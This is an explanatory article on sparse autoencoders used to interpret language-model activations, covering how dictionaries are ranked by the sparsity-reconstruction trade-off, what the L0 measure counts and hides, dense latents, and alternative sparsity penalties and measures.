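# The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as a way of ranking sparse dictionaries

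## What a sparse dictionary is and why it is judged by two numbers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary, which it learns from data. Researchers study these directions one at a time, hoping that each represents something a person can name. Different training methods produce different dictionaries for the same network, so researchers need a way to judge which is better. Since 2023, they have usually plotted how many directions each dictionary uses on a typical input against how much of the original activity is lost when the sum replaces it.

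### Activations as sums of directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which later layers compute from. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the activation that passes from layer to layer has 512 entries, so it is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, and it may combine many entries.

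Reading an activation entry by entry, or neuron by neuron, mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so features that are active together interfere with each other, and the arrangement works only if few are active at a time. If this hypothesis holds, each activation should be close to a sum of a few feature directions, and the task is to find those directions.

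SAEs may be useful even if the hypothesis is partly wrong and the network represents some of its computation non-linearly, in a way that no sum of directions captures. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would still be useful in its own right in that case.

### The encoder and the decoder

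Two equations define an SAE. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, they are

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies an activation **x** with *n* entries by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one score for each of *M* hidden units, called latents. The function σ then sets low scores to zero. In the simplest version, σ is the ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A latent is active on an input if its value after σ is above zero.

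The second line is the decoder. Each latent *i* corresponds to one column of the decoder matrix, a direction **d**ᵢ. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results, and adds an offset **b**_dec that is the same for every input. The reconstruction is therefore **b**_dec + Σ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ, and only the active latents contribute to the sum. The *M* columns are the dictionary, and *M* is its width.

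Training needs activations and nothing else. The basic recipe adjusts the weights to minimise the squared distance between **x** and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on latent activity multiplied by a coefficient λ. (Some designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents directly.)

A two-dimensional example shows why sparsity matters. Take a dictionary with no biases and three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, as are weighted averages of the two, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to use. Preferring fewer active latents selects the third direction by itself. An overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than dimensions, always leaves this kind of ambiguity.

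### Where the idea comes from

The approach is older than language models. Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, broke signals into waveforms from a redundant dictionary. Their algorithm picks the waveform that best matches the signal, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. This shortcut is necessary because finding the best possible expansion is NP-hard, as Davis, Mallat and Zhang note in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (1994). Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, learned the dictionary from photographs of natural scenes. They minimised the sum of two terms, the mean squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients, with a constant λ to set the balance. The learned dictionary consisted of small oriented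 patterns much like those that drive simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues (2023) applied the same two-term idea to the activations of language models.

Olshausen and Field had already reported both reconstruction error and sparseness. The error was 10% of the image variance. They measured sparseness by the kurtosis of the coefficients, which is higher when a distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. It rose from 7 to 20 with training.

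The SAE differs from the classical methods mainly in its encoder. Matching pursuit runs a new search for every signal, whereas an SAE computes all its latent values in one pass. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but chose the SAE, though it is cruder, for two reasons. First, it scales well, and they trained on 8 billion activations. Second, they worried that a strong search procedure might recover features that the language model itself cannot. An SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the model, so it should be about as good as the model at recovering features.

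### Why sparsity and accuracy conflict

Researchers usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on an input. They often measure accuracy by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. A lower value is better for both measures.

The toy dictionary shows the conflict between sparsity and reconstruction. Two latents rebuild the activation (4, 3) exactly, with values 4 and 3. If only one latent may be active, the best choice is the direction (0.6, 0.8) with the value 4.8, which gives (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 1.96, about 8% of the activation's squared length of 25. In general, any sum of 20 directions is also allowed when the limit is 40, so raising the limit can never make the best reconstruction worse and nearly always makes it better.

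The argument assumes a fixed dictionary. If we add a fourth direction, (0.8, 0.6), one latent can reconstruct (4, 3) perfectly. This is why *Jumping Ahead* says that more sparsity typically reduces fidelity for a given training method and a fixed dictionary size.

Either number is easy to perfect if the other is ignored. An SAE whose latents never activate has an L0 of zero, but the best it can do is output the mean activation for every input, which gives an FVU of 1. An SAE with 1,024 latents can perfectly reconstruct an activation with 512 entries by using one latent for the positive part of each entry and one for the negative part. But around 512 latents are then active on every input, and the dictionary just lists the original neurons, which nobody could interpret.

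No sparsity level between the extremes is an obvious choice. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with a range of penalty coefficients and plotted the average number of active latents against unexplained variance. The curve was smooth, with no "knee" past which further latents suddenly stop helping. They read this as some evidence that no single correct sparse decomposition exists, but added that confirming it would take many more experiments. Because the curve has no knee, comparing training methods requires SAEs at a range of sparsity levels for each method.

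### How two proxies became the standard score

Researchers have no list of the features a language model really uses, so they cannot check a dictionary against one. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of over 200 SAEs, describes sparsity and fidelity as stand-ins that researchers optimise because they lack such a list.

Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single number to guide their work but found none satisfactory. One candidate was the total information in the autoencoder and the data together, since the best dictionary should, in theory, give the most economical description. This measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked, and runs with hundreds of active latents and low error could score better on it than much sparser runs with higher error. Instead, they read latents by hand, counted how many were live and how often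 they fired, checked the reconstruction error, and tested methods on toy models where they knew the right answer.

Most of that is slow or hard to standardise. Interpretability can be scored automatically, but this is laborious. For each latent, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description from sample texts, had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict where the latent would be active, and compared the predictions with its actual activity. Their main comparison covered 150 latents per dictionary. L0 and squared error need little more than a count and a subtraction, cover every latent at once, and are close to what training already minimises. Being so easy to compute probably had a good deal to do with their success.

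By 2025, according to Karvonen and colleagues, the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction had "dominated recent SAE development", and interpretability results were often inconclusive or secondary. They consider a good sparsity-fidelity curve necessary for a good SAE but not sufficient.

### The frontier

Suppose a researcher has trained four dictionaries of equal width on activations from the same layer of the same model. The numbers are invented.

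| Dictionary | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.30 |
| B | 40 | 0.22 |
| C | 40 | 0.26 |
| D | 80 | 0.15 |

One dictionary dominates another if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on at least one. B and C both use 40 latents, but B leaves 22% of the variance unexplained and C leaves 26%. B therefore dominates C, and there is no reason to choose C over B on these two measures.

None of A, B and D dominates another, because each step down the list improves accuracy but uses more latents. These three form the frontier, the set of dictionaries that no other tested dictionary dominates. Papers often call it the Pareto frontier and draw it as a curve through the points.

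Ranking A, B and D also requires choosing how much FVU to add as a penalty for each active latent. With a penalty of 0.003, the totals are 0.36 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.39 for D, so B ranks first. A ranks first at 0.005, and D at 0.001. The right penalty depends on how the dictionary will be used and can't be determined from the activations. Someone who plans to read every active latent by hand will set it high, while someone who needs the reconstruction to stand in for the original activation will set it low. C ranks below B at any penalty.

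The coefficient λ in the training loss also sets how much sparsity counts relative to reconstruction, and researchers trace the frontier by training SAEs with different values of λ. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses this method to compare standard SAEs with a "gated" design. It claims a Pareto improvement, meaning that the gated SAEs were sparser at any given level of fidelity. This is a stronger claim than one good point on the plot, because it holds however the reader weighs sparsity against fidelity.

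A frontier like this shows the best dictionaries people have trained, which may not be the best possible. If someone trains a fifth dictionary that reaches an FVU of 0.20 with 40 latents, B is no longer on the frontier. Some curves in the gated SAE comparison don't improve steadily as L0 rises, although allowing more active latents should never make reconstruction worse. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training.

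### Width, dead latents and downstream loss

The four dictionaries in the example have the same width because changing the width can shift the whole curve. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. A wider dictionary offers more directions to choose from, so it can often match a narrower one's reconstruction with fewer active latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, yet offer no meaningful insight into the model.

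Nominal width can be misleading, though, because some latents are dead, meaning they are never or almost never active over a long stretch of data. Bricken and colleagues found that some latents died during training, and periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. When Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons on some of Pythia's internal layers, fewer than half the latents might be active enough for automatic interpretation.

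Squared error weights errors in every direction equally, but the language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also measure accuracy by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and recording how much its next-token prediction loss rises. This rise is called the downstream loss. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) rose from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of about 0.47 nats per token.

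## What L0 counts and what its average hides

L0, the sparsity axis of the plot, is the average of a simple count. For a single activation **x**, the count is

$$\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if latent *i* is active and 0 if it isn't. The notation comes from norms, but L0 is not a true norm, because doubling every latent's value leaves L0 unchanged.

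### The sum of firing frequencies

Let *pᵢ* be the firing frequency of latent *i*, meaning the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Averaging the count over tokens means averaging a sum of zeros and ones, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Since latent *i*'s zeros and ones average to *pᵢ*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

Mean L0 is therefore the sum of all the firing frequencies, whether or not the latents tend to be active together. Dividing it by the width gives the average frequency. With 131,072 latents and a mean L0 of 100, the average latent is active on about 0.08% of tokens.

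Few latents are near that average, and a handful are far above it. A latent that is active on 40% of tokens adds 0.4 to L0, as much as 400 latents that are each active on one token in a thousand. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined the most frequently active latents in a variety of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and repeatedly found the same few. One becomes more active later in the context and is active on about 40% of tokens. Another becomes more active earlier in the context (35%), a third responds to the first token (30%), and a fourth responds most strongly to repetitive text such as series of dates or chess notation (20%). Together, these four add 1.25 to L0, which is about 4% of the total in an SAE with 32 active latents per token.

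### Dense latents and the ranking of methods

Researchers often call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted dense latents in three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is. TopK SAEs keep the *k* highest scores on each token, and JumpReLU SAEs keep every score above a threshold learned for each latent. Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents. They measured how often each latent was active over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about ten million tokens in total.

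TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more dense latents than Gated SAEs, although the number fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs. This result depends on the cut-off for density. With a cut-off of 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs had about as many dense latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0. Dense latents never made up more than 0.06% of a dictionary.

In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, 0.06% is about 79 latents. If each was active on 10% of tokens, the minimum for a dense latent, together they would contribute about 8 active latents per token, and at 30% they would contribute about 24. The SAEs in this comparison had an L0 below 100, so less than a thousandth of the dictionary could account for a noticeable part of L0.

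Dense latents may affect which method appears better. JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at the same L0, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest in a footnote that removing the dense latents might push the JumpReLU curve back towards the Gated one. They think it plausible that Gated SAEs are already close to the best frontier attainable without such latents. If so, some of JumpReLU's lead comes from dense latents and would disappear without them.

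The footnote is a conjecture, and the closest thing to a test of it is an informal comment under the LessWrong post *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*. One of the JumpReLU researchers recalled there that replacing the penalty on the number of active latents with one on their values (an L1 penalty) gave worse trade-off curves, not significantly better than those of Gated SAEs. The researcher guessed that this change would also remove the dense latents, but the team hadn't checked.

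### Are dense latents noise?

If dense latents are noise, as researchers often used to assume, the plot makes a method that relies on them look better than it is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found dense latents less interpretable than other latents, though this was less true of sparser SAEs. Gao and colleagues noticed that dense latents often came with a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction, and that the less frequent of the two always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that training had failed to find a good solution and that the partner was cancelling out spurious activity.

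In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates dense latents or finds them in the activations. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. The result was the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

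Something in the activations leads SAEs to learn dense latents, but the experiment can't show that it is meaningful, because an uninformative direction with high variance would probably give the same result.

Sun and colleagues also have a simpler explanation for the opposite pairs. A latent can't take a negative value, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. They compared each latent with every other by multiplying the similarity of their encoder directions by the similarity of their decoder directions, and kept the highest product as the latent's score. A pair of exact opposites scores 1, and most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A related workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two members of a pair are never active together, and that SAEs trained from different random starting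 points learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. The subspace may therefore be real even where the individual directions are partly arbitrary.

Some dense latents have identifiable roles. In early layers, Sun and colleagues found latents that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and others that separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. Twenty-one of the dense latents at layer 25, a fifth of them, raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on the next-token prediction, but removing some of these changed how uncertain the model was about the next token. A model might need such information on every token, so there is no obvious reason for these latents to activate rarely.

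Middle-layer latents are harder to label. Some seem to stand for whatever the current text is about. One pair contrasts casino facts with the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare with a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along the directions of such pairs and had a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 53 to 80% when they came from other documents. Such a latent may be useful to the model without having a fixed meaning.

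Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports plausible interpretations for 6 of the 10 densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's layers instead of reconstructing its own input. Many of the interpretations related to tokenization or grammar.

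High-frequency latents are even less interpretable in at least one model outside language. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model of protein structure. An early comparison happened to select latents from a high-frequency band where "almost no latent is crisply interpretable", and the researchers moved their main study to lower frequencies. This finding came from choosing a sample, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test.

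Penalising dense latents is possible but may not help. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, 2025) changed the sparsity penalty to discourage them. A commenter objected that if dense latents span a real dense subspace, splitting them into latents that fire less often could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. The researchers agreed this was plausible and described the penalty as a proof of concept. On present evidence, having many dense latents isn't a reason to reject a dictionary, but two dictionaries with the same L0 may differ a lot in how much of it comes from latents that nobody can yet explain.

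### The spread across tokens

An SAE with 50 active latents on every token has an L0 of 50, and so does one with 10 active latents on half the tokens and 90 on the rest.

Even a full list of firing frequencies may not show how the number of active latents varies across tokens, because that also depends on which latents fire together. Suppose a dictionary has 10 latents that are always active and 80 more that are each active on half the tokens. If the 80 are all active on the same half, those tokens have 90 active latents and the rest have 10. If 40 are active on one half and 40 on the other, every token has 50.

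How evenly active latents are spread across tokens matters to anyone who studies how latents interact. An SAE with 50 active latents on every token has 1,225 pairs of active latents per token. An SAE with 10 active latents (45 pairs) on half its tokens and 90 (4,005 pairs) on the other half has the same L0 but averages 2,025 pairs per token, about 65% more.

The L0 of a TopK SAE is the same for every token. It equals *k* by definition, as Anthropic noted when it compared TopK and Gated SAEs in 2024. The L0 of a JumpReLU SAE varies from token to token around its average. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses TopK SAEs with *k* = 50 for Llama and Qwen models and a JumpReLU SAE with a target L0 of 50 for a Gemma model. The 50 is therefore a fixed count per token for the Llama and Qwen SAEs, but a target for the average for the Gemma SAE.

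Variation in the number of active latents per token may be useful. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts JumpReLU for Qwen3 models and describes the varying count as a way of adapting to each token. Gao and colleagues use TopK but say that forcing every token to have exactly *k* active latents is "likely suboptimal", and that it would be better to constrain the average. They found that later tokens in a context are harder to reconstruct and suspect that those tokens' activations contain more features. If that is right, a fixed *k* allows too many latents early in the context and too few later. A histogram of counts would show whether an SAE adapts in this way, which the mean can't.

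### Weak activations

L0 counts a latent with a value of 0.01 the same as one with a value of 10. Measures that account for magnitude avoid this but have other problems.

The first-token latent in GPT-2 small shows how much weak activity can add to L0. Gao and colleagues found that this latent usually has a value between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first position. It is also weakly active on many later tokens, in ways that look uninterpretable. They suspect this is interference from other activity that happens to point slightly in the same direction. Their contexts were 64 tokens long, so the first position accounts for only 1.6% of tokens, yet the latent is active on about 30%. Almost all of its contribution to L0 therefore comes from weak activity that probably has nothing to do with what it represents.

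This latent may be an extreme case, but the pattern seems common. The LessWrong post *Improving SAEs by Sqrt-ing L1 and Removing Lowest*, which studies layer 3 of Pythia-70M, describes a latent's higher activations as typically interpretable and its lowest as typically not. An SAE with many weak activations therefore has a higher L0 than its meaningful activations alone would give it, and setting the weak ones to zero can lower L0 considerably without losing much that is useful for interpretation.

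### Choices that change the number

L0 also depends on which tokens the researcher includes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed L0 on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, leaving out the special tokens that mark a sequence's start and end or pad it. Activations at these positions can be very unusual. Gao and colleagues report that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first position is more than ten times as long as those at other positions.

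Suppose that an SAE has 50 active latents on each ordinary token and 1,000 on the start token (invented numbers). Including the start token raises L0 from 50 to about 51 if the sequences are 1,024 tokens long, but to about 65 if they are 64 tokens long. Two researchers could therefore report quite different L0 values for the same SAE.

L0 also depends on where in the encoder it is measured. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports two sparsity figures for TopK SAEs, one from before the encoder selects the *k* highest scores and one from after. Only the second describes the latents that contribute to the reconstruction.

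Finally, researchers can evaluate an SAE with a different activation rule from the one they trained it with. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs and then changed *k*, so the same weights produced many points on the plot. Raising *k* slightly above its training value reduced the error further, but raising it more made the error substantially worse, because the encoder had never learned to give useful values to the extra latents. When they replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, it matched TopK below the training L0 and did worse than TopK above it.

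Some SAEs have to be evaluated with a different selection rule from the one used in training. BatchTopK SAEs select the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens during training, so the number of active latents on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) therefore evaluates them with a fixed threshold, chosen so that an average of *k* latents are active per token. It also compares the two rules on several kinds of SAE at an L0 of 64. The largest change was in a TopK SAE, where the explained variance fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511. The researchers did not consider the difference significant, but it leaves about 5% more variance unexplained at the same L0, which is enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied methods.

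### When L0 approaches the dimension of the activation

When L0 is high enough, it no longer measures sparsity in any useful sense. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, so 768 directions at right angles can reconstruct any of them perfectly. An SAE that may use 512 latents per token can reconstruct them well by learning the directions along which they vary most and using those directions for nearly every token. This is close to principal component analysis, a standard data compression method that isn't designed to produce sparsity.

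Gao and colleagues looked for dense latents by measuring the average firing frequency of the 768 most frequent latents in each SAE. Solutions with many dense latents began to appear around *k* = 256 and were clear at *k* = 512. For their narrowest SAEs, which have 2,048 latents, this follows from the firing-frequency identity. The average latent must be active on 12.5% of tokens at *k* = 256 and 25% at *k* = 512, both above the usual cut-off for a dense latent.

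Other measurements also changed at *k* = 512. Making the dictionary wider did much less to reduce the error. The latents' effects on the model's output, which had become more specific as *k* increased, became less specific. Single latents also became worse at detecting known concepts such as sentiment, and Gao and colleagues found the latents noticeably less interpretable by eye. By one automatic score, however, the latents of the 2,048-wide SAE were easy to explain. That score is higher for latents whose activity follows simple token patterns, and it was high here because it is trivial to predict when a latent is active if it is active almost everywhere.

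L0 is therefore more informative when read as a fraction of the activation's dimension. An L0 of 100 is 13% of the dimension in GPT-2 small but under 3% in Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries. In one layer of GPT-2 small, dense solutions appeared when L0 reached about a third of the dimension, but the proportion may differ in other layers and models. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that L0 can also be too low, because SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is below the correct value.

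## Other ways to measure sparsity

L0 is hard to train with. Lowering a latent's value from 3 to 2.9 doesn't change the number of active latents, so gradient descent, which adjusts weights by following slopes, has no slope to follow. L0 also ignores the size of each value and the width of the dictionary. Researchers have alternatives for training SAEs and for reporting on them. A training penalty needs a useful slope, while a reported measure has to mean the same thing for dictionaries trained in different ways.

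A code is the list of latent values for one input, and two examples show how the measures differ. The even code is (4, 4, 4, 4) and the uneven code is (13, 1, 1, 1), with all other latents zero. Every decoder direction has length one. In the table, L2 is the square root of the sum of squared values, *qᵢ* is latent *i*'s share of the total, and *N* is the width. Lower numbers mean a sparser code, except for the Hoyer measure, where higher means sparser.

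| Measure | Formula | Even code | Uneven code |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of *fᵢ* above zero | 4 | 4 |
| L1 | Σ *fᵢ* | 16 | 16 |
| Lp penalty, *p* = 0.5 | Σ *fᵢ*^0.5 | 8 | 6.6 |
| tanh penalty, *c* = 0.25 | Σ tanh(0.25 *fᵢ*) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Effective count | (L1 / L2)² | 4 | 1.5 |
| Entropy | −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ* | 2 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Hoyer, *N* = 4 | (√*N* − L1/L2) / (√*N* − 1) | 0 | 0.78 |
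| Hoyer, *N* = 16,384 | same | 0.992 | 0.998 |

### L1 and the length of decoder directions

L1 has the same slope for every active latent, so training can always lower the penalty by lowering a value. This also makes latent values too small, a side effect called shrinkage. But L1 can't distinguish the two codes, because it depends only on the total, not on how it is spread.

L1 also depends on the scale of the latents, which is arbitrary. Suppose a latent has a value of 4 and a decoder direction of length one. Halving its encoder weights and bias lowers its value to 2, and doubling the length of its decoder direction then restores its original contribution to the reconstruction. L0 hasn't changed, but L1 has fallen by 2. Training an SAE with plain L1 and no limit on decoder length could therefore shrink the penalty towards zero without making the SAE any sparser.

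Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length one. In April 2024, Anthropic removed that constraint and weighted each value by the length of its direction instead:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

Halving a latent's value while doubling the length of its direction no longer lowers the sparsity penalty. Anthropic considered this the most important change to its training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. After training, Anthropic rescales each latent so that its direction has length one, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged and makes the latent values comparable.

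The other measures based on size need the same conversion. If we divide the first latent's encoder weights and bias by 13 and multiply its direction by 13, the uneven code becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). Its effective count rises from 1.5 to 4, although L0 stays at 4 and the SAE reconstructs the same activation.

Even when decoder lengths are controlled, L1 depends on the scale of the activations. Anthropic rescales its data to a standard average length, but L1 and L0 can still rank two SAEs in opposite orders by sparsity. With λ = 5, its SAE for the neurons of a one-layer model had an L0 of 38.7 and an L1 of 11.6. Its SAE for the activation passed between layers of a four-layer model had an L0 of 33.2 and an L1 of 19.1.

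L0 and L1 can also give different results when comparing SAEs for the same activations. Anthropic found that, in some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed L1 and squared error by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%. This looks like a large improvement on a plot of L0 against error but is barely visible on a plot of L1 against error. It could happen if many latents were just above zero, since switching them off would lower L0 a lot and L1 very little. Anthropic concluded that comparisons using L0 require care because L0 can be unstable.

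### Penalties that come closer to counting

One way to make a penalty more like L0 is to raise each value to a power *p* below 1. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used the penalty

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^{p_s}$$

where *s* is the training step. When *p* is 1, this is L1. As *p* approaches 0, every positive value contributes close to 1, so the sum approaches L0. At *p* = 0.2, the slope at a value of 1 is nearly eight times the slope at 13. Training therefore pushes hard on the three small values in the uneven code and leaves the large one mostly alone.

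A low *p* makes training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution, as happened in their early experiments. Their method, *p*-annealing, keeps *p* at 1 for a while and then lowers it steadily to 0.2. Each time *p* changes, they also rescale λ so that the penalty on recent batches stays about the same. Without rescaling, a λ suited to the end of training would be far too weak at the start, because a latent with a value of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum at *p* = 1 but 0.40 at *p* = 0.2.

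*p*-annealing was tested on models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where latents can be checked against known facts about the board. It did about as well as Gated SAEs, which take more computation to train. But it can leave many latents dead. In *Aligned Training* (2026), only about 73% of latents stayed alive when *p*-annealing was used alone on Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 4,096. Combining it with a method that corrects misalignment between the encoder and decoder left almost none dead, so the penalty is probably not the only cause.

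In February 2024, Anthropic tried a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1:

$$\frac{a}{c}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Near zero, the tanh penalty has slope *a*, the same as an L1 penalty with coefficient *a*, so it still pushes barely active latents towards zero. For large values the slope is almost zero, so the penalty barely shrinks them. The constant *c* sets what counts as large. Without the factor *a*/*c*, both codes score about 0.16 at *c* = 0.01, where the penalty behaves like L1, and about 4 at *c* = 4, where it behaves like L0. Their scores differ at *c* = 0.25, as the table shows. Readers therefore need to know *c* to interpret a tanh score.

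The tanh penalty improved the trade-off between L0 and downstream loss, often by a wide margin, but the latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to latents that were active very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Varying both constants and changing the architecture didn't help, so Anthropic dropped the approach. It rejected the simple explanation that tanh fails to push down on strong activity, because a strong enough tanh penalty should then have removed the frequent latents, and it didn't.

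Anthropic later found that methods that reduce shrinkage commonly produce latents that fire often. These latents were a problem when L0 was high, but at low L0 the methods produced latents at least comparable in quality to those of standard SAEs. By January 2025, Anthropic was using tanh again, this time to train JumpReLU SAEs. It set *c* to 4 and put the decoder length inside the tanh, so that rescaling a latent can't change the penalty.

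Some penalties apply to a latent across many inputs instead of to one input across many latents. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) trains a relative of the SAE whose latents respond to products of activation entries. For each latent, it collects the values over a batch of *n* tokens and penalises

$$\frac{\text{L1}/\text{L2} - 1}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

This quantity, called the Hoyer density, is 0 if the latent is active on a single token and 1 if it has the same value on all of them. Multiplying all the values by a constant leaves it unchanged, so it creates no pressure to shrink them. A later version, in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), also subtracts a learned offset for each latent.

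Hoyer's measure, unlike L0, depends on whether we compute it across latents or across tokens. Mean L0 is the same either way because it is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. Suppose that a dictionary has one latent, always active with a value of 4, and that all the others are dead. Each token's code is as sparse as possible, but the active latent has the highest possible density. A low Hoyer density across tokens therefore shows that latents are selective, but not necessarily that few of them are active on a token.

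### Measures that take account of size

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen measures using six criteria, four of which came from the study of wealth inequality. One criterion, named after Robin Hood, requires that moving value from a large coefficient to a smaller one makes a code less sparse, as long as the larger one stays larger. Moving 3 units from the first latent in the uneven code to each of the others produces the even code, so the uneven code should count as sparser. L0 doesn't register the change. It meets only two of the six criteria: multiplying every value by a constant leaves it unchanged, and adding zeros makes the code sparser. (Hurley and Rickard define it as the number of zeros.)

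A simple fix is to count only the latents whose values exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the count is four for the even code and one for the uneven code. Hurley and Rickard object that such a count depends heavily on the threshold, which someone has to choose. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a count of this kind, along with L1 divided by L0, which is the average value of the nonzero latents. That average is 4 for both codes, so it does not distinguish them.

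The effective count has no threshold. If *k* latents are active with equal values, it equals *k*, and it falls towards 1 as one latent dominates. For the uneven code it is 256/172, or about 1.5. This low count is reasonable if we care mainly about reconstruction, because if the four directions are at right angles, dropping the three small latents loses less than 2% of the activation's squared length (3 out of 172).

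But the effective count can fall when an SAE uses more latents. Adding a fifth latent with a value of 100 to the even code reduces its effective count from 4 to 1.3, even though the other four are as active as before and a researcher would have to interpret all five to understand the activation. An SAE with one very large latent that is active on most tokens could therefore appear extremely sparse.

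Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread across latents. For the even code, each share is a quarter and the entropy is 2 bits. For the uneven code, one share is 13/16 and the other three are 1/16 each, which gives about 1 bit. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives another kind of count, 4 for the even code and about 2 for the uneven one. Hurley and Rickard's version of entropy uses shares of the squared values instead. Applying the usual entropy formula to those shares gives 0.15 bits for the uneven code, so a reported entropy should include the formula used.

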